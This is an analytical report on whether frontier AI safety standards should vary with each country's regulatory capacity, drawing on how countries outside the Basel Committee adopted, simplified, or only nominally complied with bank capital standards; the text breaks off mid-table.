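# Should frontier AI safety standards vary with a jurisdiction's regulatory capacity?

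## Capital standards, frontier AI standards and regulatory capacity

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, people use them in almost every country, and several governments have begun to write rules on how developers must test and secure them. Someone then has to read the test results, inspect the security, follow up reports of accidents and penalise firms that break the rules. Should a country with a handful of AI specialists in government have the same oversight duties as the United States, the European Union or China?

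Bank regulators have faced a version of this question since 1988, when supervisors from a group of rich countries agreed how much capital a large international bank must hold. By 2005 more than 120 countries were applying that agreement in some form. Jones and Zeitz (2017), in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, distinguish the "standard-setters" of the largest financial centres from the "standard-takers" everywhere else, whose regulators have little influence over the rules. Regulators with few staff have therefore spent almost four decades applying rules that well-staffed regulators wrote for their own banks.

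### Bank capital and its two ratios

A bank funds its loans and investments partly with money it owes, such as customers' deposits, and partly with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept. Capital is meant to absorb losses. Under the rules that the Financial Stability Institute's *Definition of capital in Basel III* (2019) summarises, common shares and retained earnings absorb losses as soon as they occur. Some long-term debt also counts as capital because its holders lose money before depositors and general creditors do if the bank fails.

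Regulators compare a bank's capital with the riskiness of its assets. They assign each type of asset a percentage, the risk weight, and multiply the asset's value by it. These weighted values add up to the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the capital ratio is capital divided by that total. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total exposures, without risk weights.

A bank with 100 of company loans, weighted at 100%, and 100 of government bonds, weighted at 0%, has risk-weighted assets of 100 × 100% + 100 × 0% = 100. If it has 8 of capital and owes the other 192 to depositors, its capital ratio is 8 ÷ 100, or 8%, and its leverage ratio is 8 ÷ 200, or 4%.

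| The bank | Loans | Bonds | Capital | Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 8 | 100 | 8% | 4% |
| After borrowing 200 to buy more bonds | 100 | 300 | 8 | 100 | 8% | 2% |
| After losing 5 on its loans instead | 95 | 100 | 3 | 95 | 3.2% | 1.5% |

A loss of 5 on the loans wipes out more than half of the bank's capital, but the depositors lose nothing. Borrowing to buy bonds doesn't change the capital ratio, because the bonds add nothing to risk-weighted assets, but it halves the leverage ratio, to below the international minimum of 3%. But if the government repaid only 95 of the 100 it owed on the bonds, the bank would lose 5, just as it did on the loans.

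Many banks entered the financial crisis of 2007–09 in roughly that condition, with capital ratios that looked strong despite heavy borrowing. The Financial Stability Institute's *Basel III leverage ratio framework* (2017) gives this as the reason for adding the leverage ratio as a backstop. (Only Tier 1 capital, the better-quality part, counts towards it; the example treats all 8 as Tier 1.) The leverage ratio also takes a regulator less work to check, because total exposures come largely from the bank's accounts, with adjustments for items such as derivatives. To check risk-weighted assets, the regulator has to verify that the bank has classified each asset correctly and, where the bank uses its own risk models, needs staff who can tell a sound model from one that understates risk.

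### The Basel Committee and the three accords

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes these standards. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, founded it at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disturbed currency markets. Its first important paper, the Concordat of 1975, divided responsibility for supervising a bank's foreign offices between the supervisor where the bank is based (the home supervisor) and the supervisor where the office operates (the host supervisor).

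The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* lists 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States, the European Union, China, Japan, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. South Africa is the only African member, and no low-income country has a seat. Supervisors from countries such as Ghana, Rwanda and Vietnam sit on a separate consultative group.

The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force, and its *Charter* gives it no supranational authority. Members decide by consensus, promise to write the standards into their own law by an agreed date, and accept peer reviews. The Committee expects full application only to members' internationally active banks and treats the standards as minimums that a country may exceed. Countries outside the Committee have no formal obligation to adopt the standards.

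Even the Committee's own members miss its deadlines. The Committee finished the latest accord in December 2017 and originally set January 2022 as the start date for most of the final package. On 1 December 2026, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a vote on the American version within the month (Schroeder 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*). The Federal Reserve is among the best-resourced supervisors in the world, so a late start is poor evidence of low capacity.

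According to the Basel Committee's history, the 1988 Basel I accord responded to concerns that the Latin American debt crisis was eroding the capital of the main international banks and that differences in national rules gave some banks a competitive advantage. It introduced a risk-weighted capital ratio and set a minimum of 8% for members to implement by the end of 1992, with at least half of that in Tier 1 capital. A 1996 amendment added a capital requirement for losses on traded assets and, for the first time, let banks use their own models to calculate a requirement.

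Basel II followed in 2004. It kept the 8% minimum but changed how banks calculate risk-weighted assets. Banks could now use grades from credit rating agencies or, with their supervisor's approval, their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. The accord also added two "pillars" to the capital requirement: a supervisor's review of each bank's own assessment of its capital needs, and public disclosure. Jones and Zeitz point out that banks generally have more money, expertise and experience for modelling risk than their supervisors do, and can calibrate the models to their own advantage.

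Basel III, agreed from 2010 onwards in response to the financial crisis, raised the minimum for Tier 1 capital from 4% to 6% of risk-weighted assets. It added buffers that banks build up in good years, the leverage ratio, extra requirements for the largest global banks, and a rule that a bank must hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. The final part, summarised in the Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017), limits how far a bank can lower its risk-weighted assets by using internal models. Once this limit is fully in force, a bank must use a figure of 72.5 if its models produce 60 and the standard weights produce 100.

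Each accord is thus harder to supervise than the one before, and the Committee wrote all three for large cross-border banks. It also has a more basic text, the Core Principles, which applies to all banks in all countries. Supervisors from outside the Group of Ten helped draft the first edition, published in 1997. The current edition, the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), has 29 principles, 13 on the powers and duties of supervisors and 16 on what banks must do. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use them to assess national supervisors.

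The Core Principles also come closest, within banking, to answering this report's question. They endorse proportionality, which means fitting rules to the size, complexity or risk of the bank. They describe its purpose as "not to dilute the robustness of standards" but to reflect local circumstances "and supervisory capacity". The Committee therefore accepts capacity as a legitimate reason for rules to differ, provided the result is no weaker. It is much less clear whether a regulator with few staff can meet that condition.

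### Standards for frontier AI

Worries about frontier AI focus on a narrow set of severe harms. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists large-scale cyberattacks, help with developing biological weapons, and systems that operate with great autonomy, commit crimes or deceive the people who train and use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms can build one. They also stress how much experts still disagree about how to measure these risks and when they will arrive.

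A safety standard for frontier AI has five main elements. In a safety framework, the developer publishes which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at set danger levels. A typical framework contains a capability threshold, such as the point at which a model could give a novice real help in making a weapon, and a list of protections the company must have in place before going further. Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. Security for model weights protects the trained parameters, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Regulators learn of serious failures through incident reports. In an outside audit, people who do not work for the developer check some or all of this.

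Companies have adopted these elements unevenly. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with general risk-management standards from the International Organization for Standardization. The company frameworks were more specific about frontier risks, and some provided for incident reports and outside testing, which the general standards rarely cover. But they often did not explain why a threshold was placed where it was, or how a test result translates into the likelihood or severity of harm. Developers also kept discretion over how much to disclose and differed on when outsiders would become involved.

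Frontier AI has no agreed counterpart to banking's 8% capital ratio, so a regulator has to judge whether the developer ran the right tests, whether the model could have done better if the testers had tried harder, and whether the protections would hold. This is closer to reviewing a bank's internal risk model, the task in bank supervision that takes the most skill, than to checking a leverage ratio. To check a leverage ratio, a supervisor divides one reported figure by another and compares the result with a minimum.

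### The parts of regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is the staff, expertise, legal powers, information and money a regulator has to check compliance with its rules and enforce them. The first two Core Principles describe these in more detail than anything yet written for AI regulators, and most of the list applies to them too.

A bank supervisor needs legal access to a bank's board, staff and records, including records held by outside service providers, and the power to order corrections, impose sanctions and withdraw the bank's licence. An AI regulator would need similar access to test results and unreleased models, and the power to stop a release. Legal powers are the easiest part of regulatory capacity to create, since a parliament can pass them quickly, but they do little for a government whose territory contains none of the developer's staff, servers or assets.

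Supervisors need information as well as the right to demand it. Jones and Zeitz argue that the adoption of Basel II and III has been patchy partly because the rules assume that supervisors have a lot of information, skilled judgement and the legal freedom to use that judgement. Some information can come from abroad, and the Core Principles call for arrangements for supervisors to share confidential findings with their foreign counterparts.

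The Basel Committee wants bank supervisors to have salaries that attract and keep qualified people, budgets for training and technology, money to hire outside experts, and travel funds for inspections and international meetings. It also wants officials protected from lawsuits over decisions they took in good faith, and funding that does not compromise their independence. Adequate pay is probably the hardest of these to provide for AI regulators, because the people who can evaluate frontier models can also work for the companies that build them. Rich countries can be short of expertise too. Ball and Ramakrishnan refer to the US government's "dearth of technical expertise" and lack of regulatory capacity on frontier AI.

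The capacity a regulator needs depends on what it supervises. The Committee asks for staff with skills "commensurate with the risk profile and systemic importance of the banks supervised", so a small team that is adequate for three simple savings banks may be inadequate for one global trading bank. Similarly, a country where people only use frontier models needs different regulatory abilities from one where a company trains them. Capacity is also distinct from willingness to enforce rules. A well-staffed regulator may choose not to act against a firm that breaks a rule, which is known as forbearance, and outsiders can find this hard to distinguish from an inability to act.

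### How a standard can vary, and on what basis

A country can depart from an international standard in four ways. It can delay the standard, so that the 8% minimum applies from a later date. It can omit a component, such as the leverage ratio, in which case nothing stops the bank in the worked example from borrowing to buy ever more bonds. It can simplify a component by keeping it in a cruder form. Basel II itself includes a simplified method for credit risk, close to Basel I, that the Committee intended for developing countries. Finally, it can tighten the standard by asking for more than the international minimum. If the regulator set the ratio at 10%, the bank would have to raise 2 more of capital or shed 20 of its loans.

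All four could occur in AI regulation. A government might require incident reporting now and outside audits three years later, or never require audits. It might accept another regulator's assessment of a model in place of its own, an arrangement known as reliance. Or it might require approval before a model is released where others require only notice.

The term "proportionality" covers regulatory choices with quite different consequences for safety. The World Bank and Basel Committee's *Proportionality in bank regulation and supervision* (2021), a survey with usable replies from 90 jurisdictions, uses it for both a "limited" set of standards and a "conservative" set stricter than the Basel text, but counts leaving a standard out altogether as non-implementation. Respondents simplified standards mainly because their banks were simple and did little business abroad, though poorer countries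 also cited a shortage of supervisory resources. A simple rule may lose very little protection when the banks are simple, but it may lose more when the banks are complicated and the rule was chosen because nobody could supervise a better one.

The basis for varying a rule matters as much as the form of the variation. A rule can depend on the jurisdiction, the firm or the activity. The detailed Basel standards depend on both the jurisdiction and the firm, since the Basel Committee expects member jurisdictions to apply them to their internationally active banks. Many countries go further and sort their banks into tiers, most often by importance to the financial system and by complexity. Risk weights depend on the activity, so the same bank needs more capital for a company loan than for a government bond.

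In AI policy, the debate has mostly been about whether to regulate the firm or the activity. Several laws and bills apply their duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this threshold is a poor proxy for danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a 2024 Californian bill. They would apply duties to developers instead, for example to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year. That rule would have covered o1-mini, but it would miss a small firm that takes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and makes it more dangerous at little cost.

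If a low-capacity country sets lighter duties for every developer under its law, a large developer can move there to benefit from them. This is regulatory arbitrage, which respondents to the World Bank and Basel Committee survey named as a difficulty in designing tiers even within a single country. If the lighter duties instead depend on the developer's size or on what its model can do, a large developer gains nothing by moving. But someone in the new country still has to establish how large the developer is and what the model can do, which takes regulatory capacity.

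## What regulators outside the Basel Committee adopted, simplified and left out

Countries outside the Basel Committee can adopt all, part or none of an accord, and most have adopted part. Two surveys, each covering 100 non-member jurisdictions, record what regulators had adopted by 2015 and by 2018. Their choices depended partly on how hard a rule was to supervise, but most also left out one of the easiest rules to supervise, and many set minimum ratios above the Basel ones.

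### Two counts of adoption

The Financial Stability Institute, a research and training arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, surveyed regulators outside the Committee about which parts of Basel II and III they had put into force, and when. Jones and Zeitz sorted the replies for 2004 to 2015 into ten components of Basel II and eight of Basel III. By 2015, jurisdictions had adopted an average of 3.52 of the Basel II components and 1.34 of the Basel III components. Twenty-nine jurisdictions had adopted nothing from Basel II, while 15 had adopted at least eight components. For Basel III, 59 had adopted nothing and five had adopted at least six components.

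The averages understate adoption, because Basel II offers alternative methods for the same risk and Jones and Zeitz count each method as a component. Its ten components are three methods for credit risk, three for operational risk (losses from failed systems, staff errors or outside events), two for market risk (losses on traded assets), supervisory review and public disclosure. A regulator that covered every risk with a simple method, ruled out internal models and adopted both supervisory review and public disclosure would therefore score only five or six. The average of 3.52 is still well below that. Similarly, one of the eight Basel III components concerns banks of global importance, and almost no country outside the Committee is home to such a bank.

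Regulators mostly chose the parts that are easier to supervise. Of the 66 jurisdictions that adopted any of Basel II's capital calculations, 59 adopted rules on credit risk, 57 on operational risk and only 38 on market risk. Nineteen allowed banks to use internal models for at least one type of risk, a number that had not grown since 2010. Of the 41 jurisdictions that had started on Basel III, 34 used its stricter definition of capital, but only 16 had the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that supervisors may demand when they judge that lending is growing dangerously fast. Jones and Zeitz point out that Basel I ran to 30 pages, Basel II to more than 300 and Basel III to more than 600.

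*The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* (Hohl, Sison and colleagues, 2018) found much more adoption in May 2018, with 60 jurisdictions under Basel III, 10 under Basel II and 30 under Basel I. This count was taken three years after the earlier one, but the two also measure different things. The paper classes a jurisdiction under Basel III once it has the accord's definition of capital, its minimum ratios and at least two of Basel II's risk calculations. A jurisdiction can meet that test without a leverage ratio or any liquidity rule.

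Europe also raises the total, since 31 of the 33 European jurisdictions in the 2018 survey were under Basel III. Of those 33, 23 follow EU law, so a single legislative decision accounts for a large share of the 60 jurisdictions on Basel III. Among the 67 jurisdictions outside Europe, 29 were on Basel III and 29 were still on Basel I. In Africa, six of 15 were on Basel III.

Both surveys were voluntary and relied largely on regulators' own answers. Jones and Zeitz suspect that regulators implementing the standards are more likely to reply, which would inflate the figures. They also cite spot checks of national legislation that found the replies generally accurate, and Hohl and colleagues supplemented the survey replies by reading published laws and regulations. The 2018 sample has 15 African countries, whereas the earlier one has 22 from sub-Saharan Africa alone, so the later count probably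 under-represents the regulators with the fewest staff. Neither count covers enforcement, so a country that wrote a rule into law and never applied it would score the same as one that applied it strictly.

### The rules that most regulators left out

Hohl and colleagues asked about five standards. Besides the capital rules and the leverage ratio, they covered the large exposures rule, which caps what a bank may lend to one borrower or group of connected borrowers, and the two liquidity rules of Basel III. The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to get through 30 days of stress, and the net stable funding ratio requires it to fund long-term assets with money that lenders cannot quickly withdraw.

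| Standard | Jurisdictions using a Basel version | Using a rule of their own | Using neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Large exposures | 52 | 39 | 9 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | 54 | 27 | 19 |
| Leverage ratio | 16 | 4 | 80 |
| Net stable funding ratio | 15 | 1 | 84 |

Many regulators with their own liquidity and large-exposure rules wrote them before Basel III, and these rules are usually cruder. One Asian regulator requires conventional banks to hold liquid assets worth 19% of their deposits, which a supervisor can check without modelling how depositors behave in a panic. The net stable funding ratio is harder to replace. Hohl and colleagues suggest that banks in countries with small capital markets have few places to raise long-term money.

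A shortage of skilled staff can hardly be the main reason 80 of the 100 jurisdictions did without the leverage ratio, since the ratio is simple to check. The EU countries in the survey did without it because EU law at the time required banks to report the ratio to supervisors but set no binding minimum.

In the 2020 World Bank and Basel Committee survey, regulators tended to apply a standard in full when it was simple or came with a standard method, and to adapt it when it was less onerous but still workable. They skipped standards that were complex, left no room for national choices and were hard to simplify. More respondents had skipped each standard than had adapted it, except for the capital calculations and corporate governance. This suggests that an international body has to write the simple version of a standard itself if it wants regulators with few resources to adopt it.

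### Three ways of tailoring a rule

Of the 100 jurisdictions in the 2018 survey, 97 had modified the risk-weighted capital rules. Hohl and colleagues count any difference from the Basel text, including a higher minimum ratio, so these jurisdictions had not necessarily weakened the rules. They found that regulators used three methods, sometimes in combination.

Some regulators sort banks into categories and apply different rules to each. Five countries relied on this method alone. One of them applied Basel III to its commercial banks and Basel I to its development finance institutions, which it also exempted from the liquidity coverage ratio and the leverage ratio.

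Another method is to keep one set of rules but excuse banks from a single requirement if they meet a stated condition. Twenty-four countries used this method, 23 of them European, and the requirement was nearly always market risk. In the usual European version, a bank qualifies if its trading book, the assets it holds to trade, is normally below both 5% of total assets and €15 million. A bank with €200 million of assets and an €8 million trading book qualifies, but one with €1 billion of assets and a €30 million trading book does not, although trading is a smaller share of its business. Banks that qualify still need capital for their traded assets, under the easier credit-risk weights.

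The condition works only if banks classify their assets honestly. Hohl and colleagues warn that a bank can stay under the limit by trading through accounting categories outside the trading book, such as assets "available for sale". The supervisor's staff have to check for this.

The most common method is to change a rule for every bank. All the Basel I and Basel II countries did this, and 55 countries used no other method. In 26 of the 30 Basel I countries, no bank had to hold capital against market risk. Some regulators in Basel II countries gave every company loan a risk weight of 100% regardless of the borrower's credit rating, so supervisors did not have to check ratings.

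Sorting banks into tiers seems to take resources. In the World Bank and Basel Committee survey, about half of the jurisdictions that tailored their rules used tiers, but no low-income or South Asian respondent did. Banks in those jurisdictions may have been too alike to need tiers. Still, a regulator that uses tiers must set the thresholds, move banks between tiers and deal with banks that deliberately stay just below a threshold. A frontier AI regime that varied duties by developer would need staff to do the same work.

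### Simpler rules with higher ratios

Many countries that adopted an older or simpler accord also demanded more capital than it required. Of the 30 Basel I countries in the 2018 survey, 17 set the minimum capital ratio between 9% and 15%, above the required 8%. Seven of the 10 Basel II countries also exceeded 8%, with minimums of 10% to 12%, as did 18 of the 60 Basel III countries, with minimums of up to 15%. Fifteen of those 18 were outside Europe. Five of the 16 countries that adopted the leverage ratio also set it higher, at 5% or 6% instead of 3%.

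For a regulator with few specialists, this is a sensible trade-off. The bank in the earlier example has 100 of loans and 100 of government bonds, and must hold at least 8 in capital. If the regulator raises the ratio from 8% to 12%, the bank must hold 12. The extra 4 covers losses from risks that nobody has measured, including market risk, and the supervisor needs no new skills to check it.

The higher ratios make these countries' standards look stronger than they are, for two reasons. First, Basel III adds a buffer of 2.5% to its 8% minimum and accepts fewer kinds of capital, so a Basel I country with a 10% ratio may require less capital than a Basel III country with the standard one. Second, Jones and Zeitz note that accounting weaknesses can put the quality of reported capital in doubt. If the bank with 12 of capital has failed to write off 5 of bad loans, its true capital is 7 and its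 ratio is 7 ÷ 95, or about 7.4%. A country that raises its ratio therefore still needs supervisors who can examine a loan book.

Some countries set looser limits than Basel's, and others set stricter ones. The 2014 Basel rule limits a bank's lending to one borrower, or one connected group, to 25% of its Tier 1 capital. Some regulators set the limit at 15% or 20%. Others allowed 40%, and one let subsidiaries of foreign banks lend up to 75% in foreign currency to a connected group.

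### Internal models without backstops

Dropping one component can make another dangerous. The clearest example is allowing internal models without backstops, because a bank that uses its own model can lower its capital requirement, deliberately or by mistake. Two backstops limit the damage. One is the leverage ratio, which does not depend on the model, and the other is a capital floor like the 72.5% limit in the final Basel III package. The floor that regulators used in 2018 came from Basel II and was 80% of the Basel I requirement.

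Of the 60 Basel III countries in the survey, 40 allowed internal models for at least one type of risk. Only six of the 40 had adopted the leverage ratio, and 24 had the capital floor. Hohl and colleagues publish these figures by region, so readers can work out how many countries had neither.

| Basel III countries allowing internal models | Europe | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 15 | 40 |
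| With the leverage ratio | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| With the capital floor | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| With neither | 1 | 9 | 10 |

No country had both the leverage ratio and the floor, because every country with the ratio was outside Europe and every country with the floor was inside it. Subtracting the 6 countries with one and the 24 with the other from the total of 40 leaves 10 with neither. The number with no backstop of any kind may be a little lower, because four jurisdictions in the survey had leverage rules of their own design. If all four were among the ten, it would be six.

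Suppose the example bank's model cuts the risk weight on its loans from 100% to 40%. Its risk-weighted assets fall from 100 to 40, and its minimum capital falls from 8 to 3.2. The bank could then pay out the difference to its shareholders and replace it with deposits. If it later loses 5 on its loans, whether its capital covers the loss depends on which backstop the regulator kept.

| Rule in force | Minimum capital | Capital left after a loss of 5 |
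|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | 8 | 3 |
| Internal model, no backstop | 3.2 | −1.8 |
| Internal model and a 3% leverage ratio | 6 | 1 |
| Internal model and a floor at 80% of Basel I | 6.4 | 1.4 |

In the second row, the bank is insolvent and its depositors bear part of the loss. A regulator in this position has allowed internal models, the component that needs the most supervisory skill, and left out the components that protect against a shortage of that skill. The 20 Basel III countries that ruled out internal models took the safer course, which also required fewer staff.

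The leverage ratio was still useful to those 20. Hohl and colleagues calculate that a 3% leverage ratio requires more capital than the 8% capital ratio whenever a bank's average risk weight is below 37.5%, since 37.5% × 8% = 3%. A bank with 100 of loans and 300 of government bonds has an average risk weight of 25%. The capital ratio requires it to hold 8 of capital, and the leverage ratio requires 12.

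Frontier AI rules could have the same weakness. A government short of staff might accept developers' own evaluations, because developers have most of the technical expertise, and drop outside audits as too expensive to organise. It would then depend entirely on tests it could not check.

### Official advice on simplifying

In 2011 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 economies, joined the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in advising countries with limited supervisory capacity and few international banking ties to meet the Core Principles first. These countries should then move to the newer capital standards only at a pace that suited them. The advice puts the ability to supervise before the adoption of new rules. A country reverses that order when it adopts internal models before it can examine them.

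In November 2019 the Committee and its consultative group issued a joint statement on proportionality. According to the World Bank and Basel Committee's summary, even members' internationally active banks are not expected to use internal models. Non-members may adopt rules "broadly consistent with the principles" of the relevant standards, provided that banks end up no less resilient, a condition that also appears in the Core Principles.

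This leaves national regulators to work out much for themselves. The Committee has deliberately never defined "internationally active", and Hohl and colleagues found in 2018 that there was no international guidance on how a country should adapt the rules to its own banks. Non-members wanted such guidance, partly because they need outsiders to regard their rules as rigorous, and sensible simplification can be hard to distinguish from weaker requirements.

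*Simple, resilient and proportional* (Beissinger, Coelho and Zamil, 2026) compares special regimes for small banks in Brazil, China, the EU, Switzerland, the UK and the United States. The American and Swiss regimes replace the risk-weighted ratio with a leverage ratio above the Basel minimum. China drops the capital buffers and the market-risk requirement but raises the minimum for common equity, the best-quality capital. From 1 January 2027, eligible British banks will be able to combine several capital buffers into one. The EU mainly shortens reporting forms and leaves capital requirements much the same.

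Beissinger, Coelho and Zamil advise regulators to pair each simplification with a safeguard in the conditions for entry. A regulator that waives the market-risk requirement, for example, should admit only banks with small trading books. The concession depends on the firm, so a bank that outgrows the conditions loses it wherever it is based. All six regimes belong to Committee members, though, and Beissinger, Coelho and Zamil describe how the regimes work without showing that small banks under them are safer. Some of the recent interest in simplifying also comes from governments that want faster economic growth, so a lighter rule doesn't necessarily mean that a regulator lacks the means to apply a heavier one.

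### Late and partial adoption inside the Committee

The Committee's members delayed the start of the final Basel III package by a year, to January 2023, and most of them missed the new date too. According to the Basel Committee (2026), three-quarters of member jurisdictions had published all the final rules by 30 September 2026, and 47% had put them all into effect. The revised rules on credit and operational risk and the new floor for internal models applied in around 85% of member jurisdictions, and the revised market-risk rules in just over 40%. Nearly all members have told their banks to apply the whole package by April 2027, more than four years late.

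Adoption was weaker and more uneven a year earlier. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* that, in September 2025, seven of the 28 jurisdictions had not drafted rules for at least one of the eight revised standards. Neither Turkey nor India had any of the revised rules fully in effect.

The United States has not finished adopting the 2017 Basel agreement either. Its regulators proposed a version in 2023, then withdrew it in March 2026 and issued three new proposals (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) said the same day that these would bring the country "closer to fulfilling" its commitment to the agreement, not that they would fulfil it. The proposals set no compliance date. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reports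 that bank risk teams would struggle to get money for the work without one. The Federal Reserve has not yet voted on the final version.

The American delay then led jurisdictions that were ready to proceed to postpone their own rules. The EU began to apply most of the package on 1 January 2025 but postponed the market-risk part twice, to 2027, because it did not want its banks to face stricter trading rules than their American competitors. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, delayed its start date by a year, to 1 January 2027, citing uncertainty about the American plans. Both regulators had enough staff and legal powers but delayed to protect the position of their banks, and a regulator in a poorer country may delay for the same reason.

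Committee members have also departed from the text they agreed to. In 2014 the Committee's peer reviewers graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, in part because the EU had softened the treatment of some exposures. The EU kept several of those concessions in later legislation.

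## Why regulators adopted the standards, and why some rules stayed on paper

In January 2016, three days after other governments lifted economic sanctions on Iran, the governor of its central bank said he would move quickly to adopt the latest Basel standards. Foreign companies were looking for business in Iran and saw its banks as a weak point. Jones (2020), in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, gives this as one example of a wider puzzle, which is that governments with no say over the standards adopt them, often sooner than the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) advise. In 2015 only three of the eleven jurisdictions in her study had adopted any part of Basel II or III. By January 2019 ten had, and concern about financial risk was rarely the main reason.

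Some governments adopted the standards against specific advice. IMF and World Bank teams assessing Rwanda's financial sector discouraged the country from adopting Basel II, but its politicians committed to Basel II and III in 2015, and by 2019 Rwanda had adopted ten components.

### The eleven case studies

Jones and thirteen co-authors studied four low-income and seven lower-middle-income jurisdictions in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Such countries seemed the least likely to adopt complex rules, because their banks are small and lend mostly at home, and their supervisors are short of staff. The researchers used official documents and interviews with more than 200 regulators, bankers and other experts to trace how each regulator had responded to the accords since the late 1990s. The interviews ran from September 2016 to February 2018, according to the Global Economic Governance Programme's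 *Developing countries navigating global banking standards*.

The table counts components the same way as the earlier survey of 100 jurisdictions, with a maximum of 18. "Ambitious" adoption includes at least one of the more complex components, such as internal models or liquidity rules. "Selective" adoption covers only the simpler methods and basic capital rules.

| Jurisdiction | Who drove the decision | Components adopted by January 2019 | Outcome |
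|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Politicians | 14 | Ambitious adoption |
| Rwanda | Politicians | 10 | Ambitious adoption |
| Ghana | Politicians | 8 | Ambitious adoption |
| West African Economic and Monetary Union (eight countries) | IMF | 10 | Ambitious adoption |
| Tanzania | Regulators | 8 | Selective adoption |
| Kenya | Regulators | 7 | Selective adoption |
| Bolivia | Regulators | 5 | Selective adoption |
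| Nigeria | Regulators | 6 | Mock compliance |
| Angola | Politicians | 5 | Mock compliance |
| Vietnam | Politicians | 3 | Mock compliance |
| Ethiopia | Politicians | 0 | No adoption |

Seven of the eleven countries moved towards the international standards in practice, three did so only on paper, and one stayed away. The number of components a country adopted is a poor guide to which group it belongs to. Nigeria adopted more than Bolivia, but its regulators did not enforce them.

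The researchers agreed on their common explanation in June 2017, after most of the fieldwork had begun, and based it partly on the cases. The cases therefore illustrate the explanation well but are not an independent test of it.

### Pressures for and against adoption

An investor in London cannot easily tell whether supervisors in Accra examine loan books properly, but can quickly find out whether Ghana has adopted Basel II. Politicians who want foreign capital therefore use adoption as a signal. Ghana moved towards Basel under the New Patriotic Party, which wanted to make the country a financial hub for West Africa. Its rival, the National Democratic Congress, cared more about lending to domestic industry and did not make adoption a priority. Rwanda's government also wanted to make Kigali a financial hub.

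Banks that want to expand abroad have an interest in the same signal. Host supervisors have to judge whether a bank's home supervisor is competent, and they often use adoption of the Basel standards as a shortcut. This matters even for very poor countries such as Togo, which is the home supervisor of Ecobank, a bank operating in 36 countries.

Supervisors also copy one another. They meet in regional networks where the Basel standards are the common reference point, and a regulator who has followed "international best practice" is harder to blame after a crisis. Finally, the IMF and the World Bank promote the standards through loan conditions, training centres and officials who move between these institutions and their national central banks. In the West African Economic and Monetary Union, the IMF encouraged adoption by a regional central bank that national politicians could not easily overrule.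 But the IMF did not always recommend adoption. Belize reported that it had stayed out of Basel II on the IMF's direct recommendation.

Governments that direct credit to chosen industries have good reason to hold back from adopting the Basel standards, which assume that banks lend on market terms and that supervisors work without political instructions. Bolivia's 2013 financial services law tried to combine the two approaches, providing for all of Basel II, including internal models, while giving the state wide powers to steer lending. Politicians and business families who use banks to lend to their allies have a less respectable reason to resist, since proper supervision would expose the loans.

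Regulators may doubt that rules written for global banks suit the banks they supervise. Weak domestic banks also object, because a stricter count of their capital could reveal that they are close to failure, and because compliance is expensive. Jones cites an estimate that Basel II's internal models for credit risk cost $42 million per bank.

Jones expected foreign banks to lobby for adoption to gain an advantage over local rivals, but reports that they did not. They made good profits under the existing rules and adapted to them. The Pakistan case does not fit this finding well, since foreign banks there were the central bank's main partners in introducing Basel II.

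A sceptical regulator can partly satisfy both sides by adopting the standards without their hardest components. Investors and rating agencies that use adoption as a short cut seldom distinguish full from partial adoption, so the country keeps most of the benefit to its reputation. Tanzania and Kenya took roughly this approach. When both sets of pressures are strong, a government may instead adopt a rule and not enforce it.

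### What counts as mock compliance

The term comes from research on East Asia after the financial crisis of 1997–98, when most governments in the region promised to adopt international best practice. In *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?*, Walter (2004) distinguishes formal compliance, where the rules are in place, from real compliance, where supervisors and banks follow them. He found that formal compliance was often high while real compliance failed. In *Governing finance*, which covers Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, Walter (2008) argues that this happened because many firms were in deep trouble or under family control, so real compliance would have been very expensive for them and politically difficult for their governments.

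Outsiders did little to close the gap between rules and practice. The IMF and the World Bank assess countries against the standards, but governments can decline an assessment or keep the result private. Walter shows that by February 2004 China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had published no assessments, while Hong Kong had published ten and South Korea nine. He also doubts that the two institutions have a strong interest in exposing failures.

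*Compliance with international regulatory regimes* (Chey 2006) uses a narrower idea, "cosmetic compliance", in which authorities adjust how they apply a standard so that banks meet its wording without fulfilling its purpose. Japan, for example, kept national accounting rules that let its banks hold much less capital than Basel I intended. Jones defines mock compliance as issuing rules that match the international standard and then deliberately not enforcing them.

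The example bank from earlier, with 100 of loans and 8 of capital, helps distinguish these definitions. If borrowers will never repay 5 of the loans, the bank's true capital ratio is 3.2%.

| Situation | Ratio the bank reports | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 3.2% | Orders the bank to raise capital or shrink |
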